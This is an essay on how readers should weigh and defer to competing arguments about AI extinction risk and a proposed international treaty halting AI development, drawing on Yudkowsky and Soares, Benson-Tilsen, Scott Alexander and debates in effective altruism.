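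In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement, and that treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons offer some precedent for checking compliance. The precedents are mixed. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran a large weapons program anyway. This supports their insistence on monitoring, but it also means that a ban would depend heavily on whether monitoring is possible. Inspectors could probably find a huge data center, but they would have more trouble finding a small group of researchers working on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues recognize the problem of trust and make verification a key part of their plan.

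A recommendation to halt AI development also includes a claim about the alternatives. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky as calling anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death." To accept this, a reader would need evidence, beyond an explanation of the danger, that testing models, limiting chip sales and slowing development would achieve almost nothing.

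Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. That matters much more to someone deciding whether to spend ten years campaigning for the agreement than to someone asked whether governments should sign it.

Putting rough numbers on the parts shows which evidence would change a reader's mind most. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of the diagnosis, gives the forecast a 60% chance if the diagnosis is right, and gives the agreement a 40% chance of working if the diagnosis and forecast are both right. The chance that all three hold is

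0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.22

or 22%. A brilliant explanation that raised the reader's confidence in the diagnosis to 99% would increase the total only to 24%. Evidence on verification that raised the 40% to 70% would increase it to 38%. A 22% chance of preventing human extinction could still justify a very expensive policy, so a low total is not a reason to reject the agreement.

The next step is to read equally clear opponents and note which part of the argument each disputes. Barnett and colleagues reject the diagnosis, while Amodei accepts much of it but doubts that a halt would hold. Some people who take the danger seriously are even more pessimistic about treaties and think that stopping everyone would require something like a world government. Other critics contest the book's case for doom. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book critically for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled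 Questions*, and Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) rejects the book's warning outright.

If Yudkowsky won an argument with Barnett about how training works, he would still not have answered Amodei's objection about what other companies and governments would do.

### Deferring openly

Even a careful reader will end up taking someone's word for parts of the table. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that people acknowledge this by naming the person they are relying on, separating what they worked out themselves from what they borrowed, and saying what would make them stop deferring. For example, someone might stop trusting an expert after learning that the expert had often made plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong. If anyone challenges a borrowed opinion, the person who borrowed it can send the challenger to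 debate the source.

Benson-Tilsen gives an example about AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Instead of asserting that alignment is hard, a person could say that they haven't tried it themselves, but that all the experts whose writing on AI makes sense to them say it is hard. Benson-Tilsen points out that this person's own contribution is the judgment about whose writing makes sense. The person is inferring good judgment from clear explanation, and says so openly enough that a listener can discount the inference.

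A commenter on *The problem of graceful deference* worried about losing the best arguments for a position, which let other people test it even if the speaker believes it for another reason. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should give both the best argument and their actual reason where they can. His proposal lets listeners see that a hundred opinions may come from one person, which they need to know to apply Goldman's test of independence, though it doesn't make that person any more reliable.

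### Refusing to be persuaded

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a more stubborn response in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit imagined cosmic disasters, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other crackpots. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what the professors of archaeology said.

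Alexander's reasoning follows from Bayes' theorem. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to a reader as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence, and the reader should keep the belief they started with. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post gave an extreme case from the comic strip *Peanuts*, arguing that Charlie Brown should refuse to kick Lucy's football even if she hands him a formal proof that she won't pull it away.

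A newcomer to AI risk who finds several opposed writers equally convincing is much like the young Alexander. But Alexander could defer to archaeologists, who had studied the evidence for generations and largely agreed. AI strategy has no comparable profession. A reader who ignores all the arguments and assumes things will turn out fine is still making a forecast, with less support than the writers have for theirs.

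Alexander limits his advice to fields he knows little about, where arguments are notoriously deceptive, and says that in most cases he does trust his own reasoning. He also accepts that the advice has a drawback. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to fall for nonsense, but only they can discover that a basic and widely held belief is wrong. In 2005, someone following his rule would probably have dismissed the idea that AI could endanger humanity.

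### Judging for oneself

Wei Dai thought people planning careers in AI risk could have formed their own views on strategy, while Benson-Tilsen thought the questions were too hard for newcomers to master. Both can be right, because a person can check a few important steps without mastering the whole subject.

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen himself gives some of the best reasons to be wary of deferring to others. People who borrow an opinion don't get the details that produced it, so they can't revise it properly when the evidence changes. For example, someone who supports a treaty only because Yudkowsky does won't know whether a new way of hiding a data center should change their mind. People who plan to defer also have less reason to look for new information. One reader suggested that researchers should defer mainly about what is worth investigating, and then use their own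 judgment to investigate it.

Readers of essays also face what *Deferring* describes as a lack of bandwidth. An adviser who would make an excellent decision with all the facts may not know the reader's circumstances, and the advice may be too detailed to pass on. In the worst case, a reader guesses from an article what the writer would say and defers to that guess. Someone choosing a career because of a famous essay on AI is often doing this, and might find a ten-minute conversation with a less famous adviser more useful.

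Deferring too little also causes problems. Nobody has time to investigate vaccines, tariffs and machine learning personally, and the students in Tetlock's study forecast far worse than the experts did. Groups also need some people to follow a plan they didn't choose. Cotton-Barratt warns of a situation where "nobody can make bets which involve coordinating more than 6 people." People can accept a leader's plan in order to coordinate and still say they disagree with it.

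### When everyone follows the same adviser

Deferring can make sense for each person and still harm the group. Joey (2022) reports in *Deference Culture in EA* often meeting people deeply involved in effective altruism who defer on major questions, such as which cause to support or which career to pursue, without looking into those questions themselves. Garfinkel worries especially about newcomers in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, because they may be the most inclined to defer to famous people and the least aware of how much opinions vary.

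Suppose ten funders each choose between two approaches to a problem, only one of which would work. If they all follow the same adviser, who is right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that nobody funds the approach that works. If each judges independently and is right 60% of the time, an average of six funders choose correctly instead of seven, but the chance that nobody does is only about one in 10,000. Real funders read many of the same essays and make some of the same mistakes, so they would all be wrong more often. Still, if the right approach needs only a few funders to succeed, the group is much safer when its members judge for themselves, even though each is a worse judge than the adviser.

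*Epistemic deference* distinguishes deferring to one person from deferring to many by averaging their views, which usually reduces error if their mistakes differ. Averaging works well for a probability, such as the chance that an agreement would hold, but less well for a plan, since half a treaty combined with half a race could be worse than either one in full. For plans, a group can instead divide its money and people among several approaches. A funder who expects everyone else to follow the same adviser therefore has a reason to back a different approach, even if that adviser is the best available.
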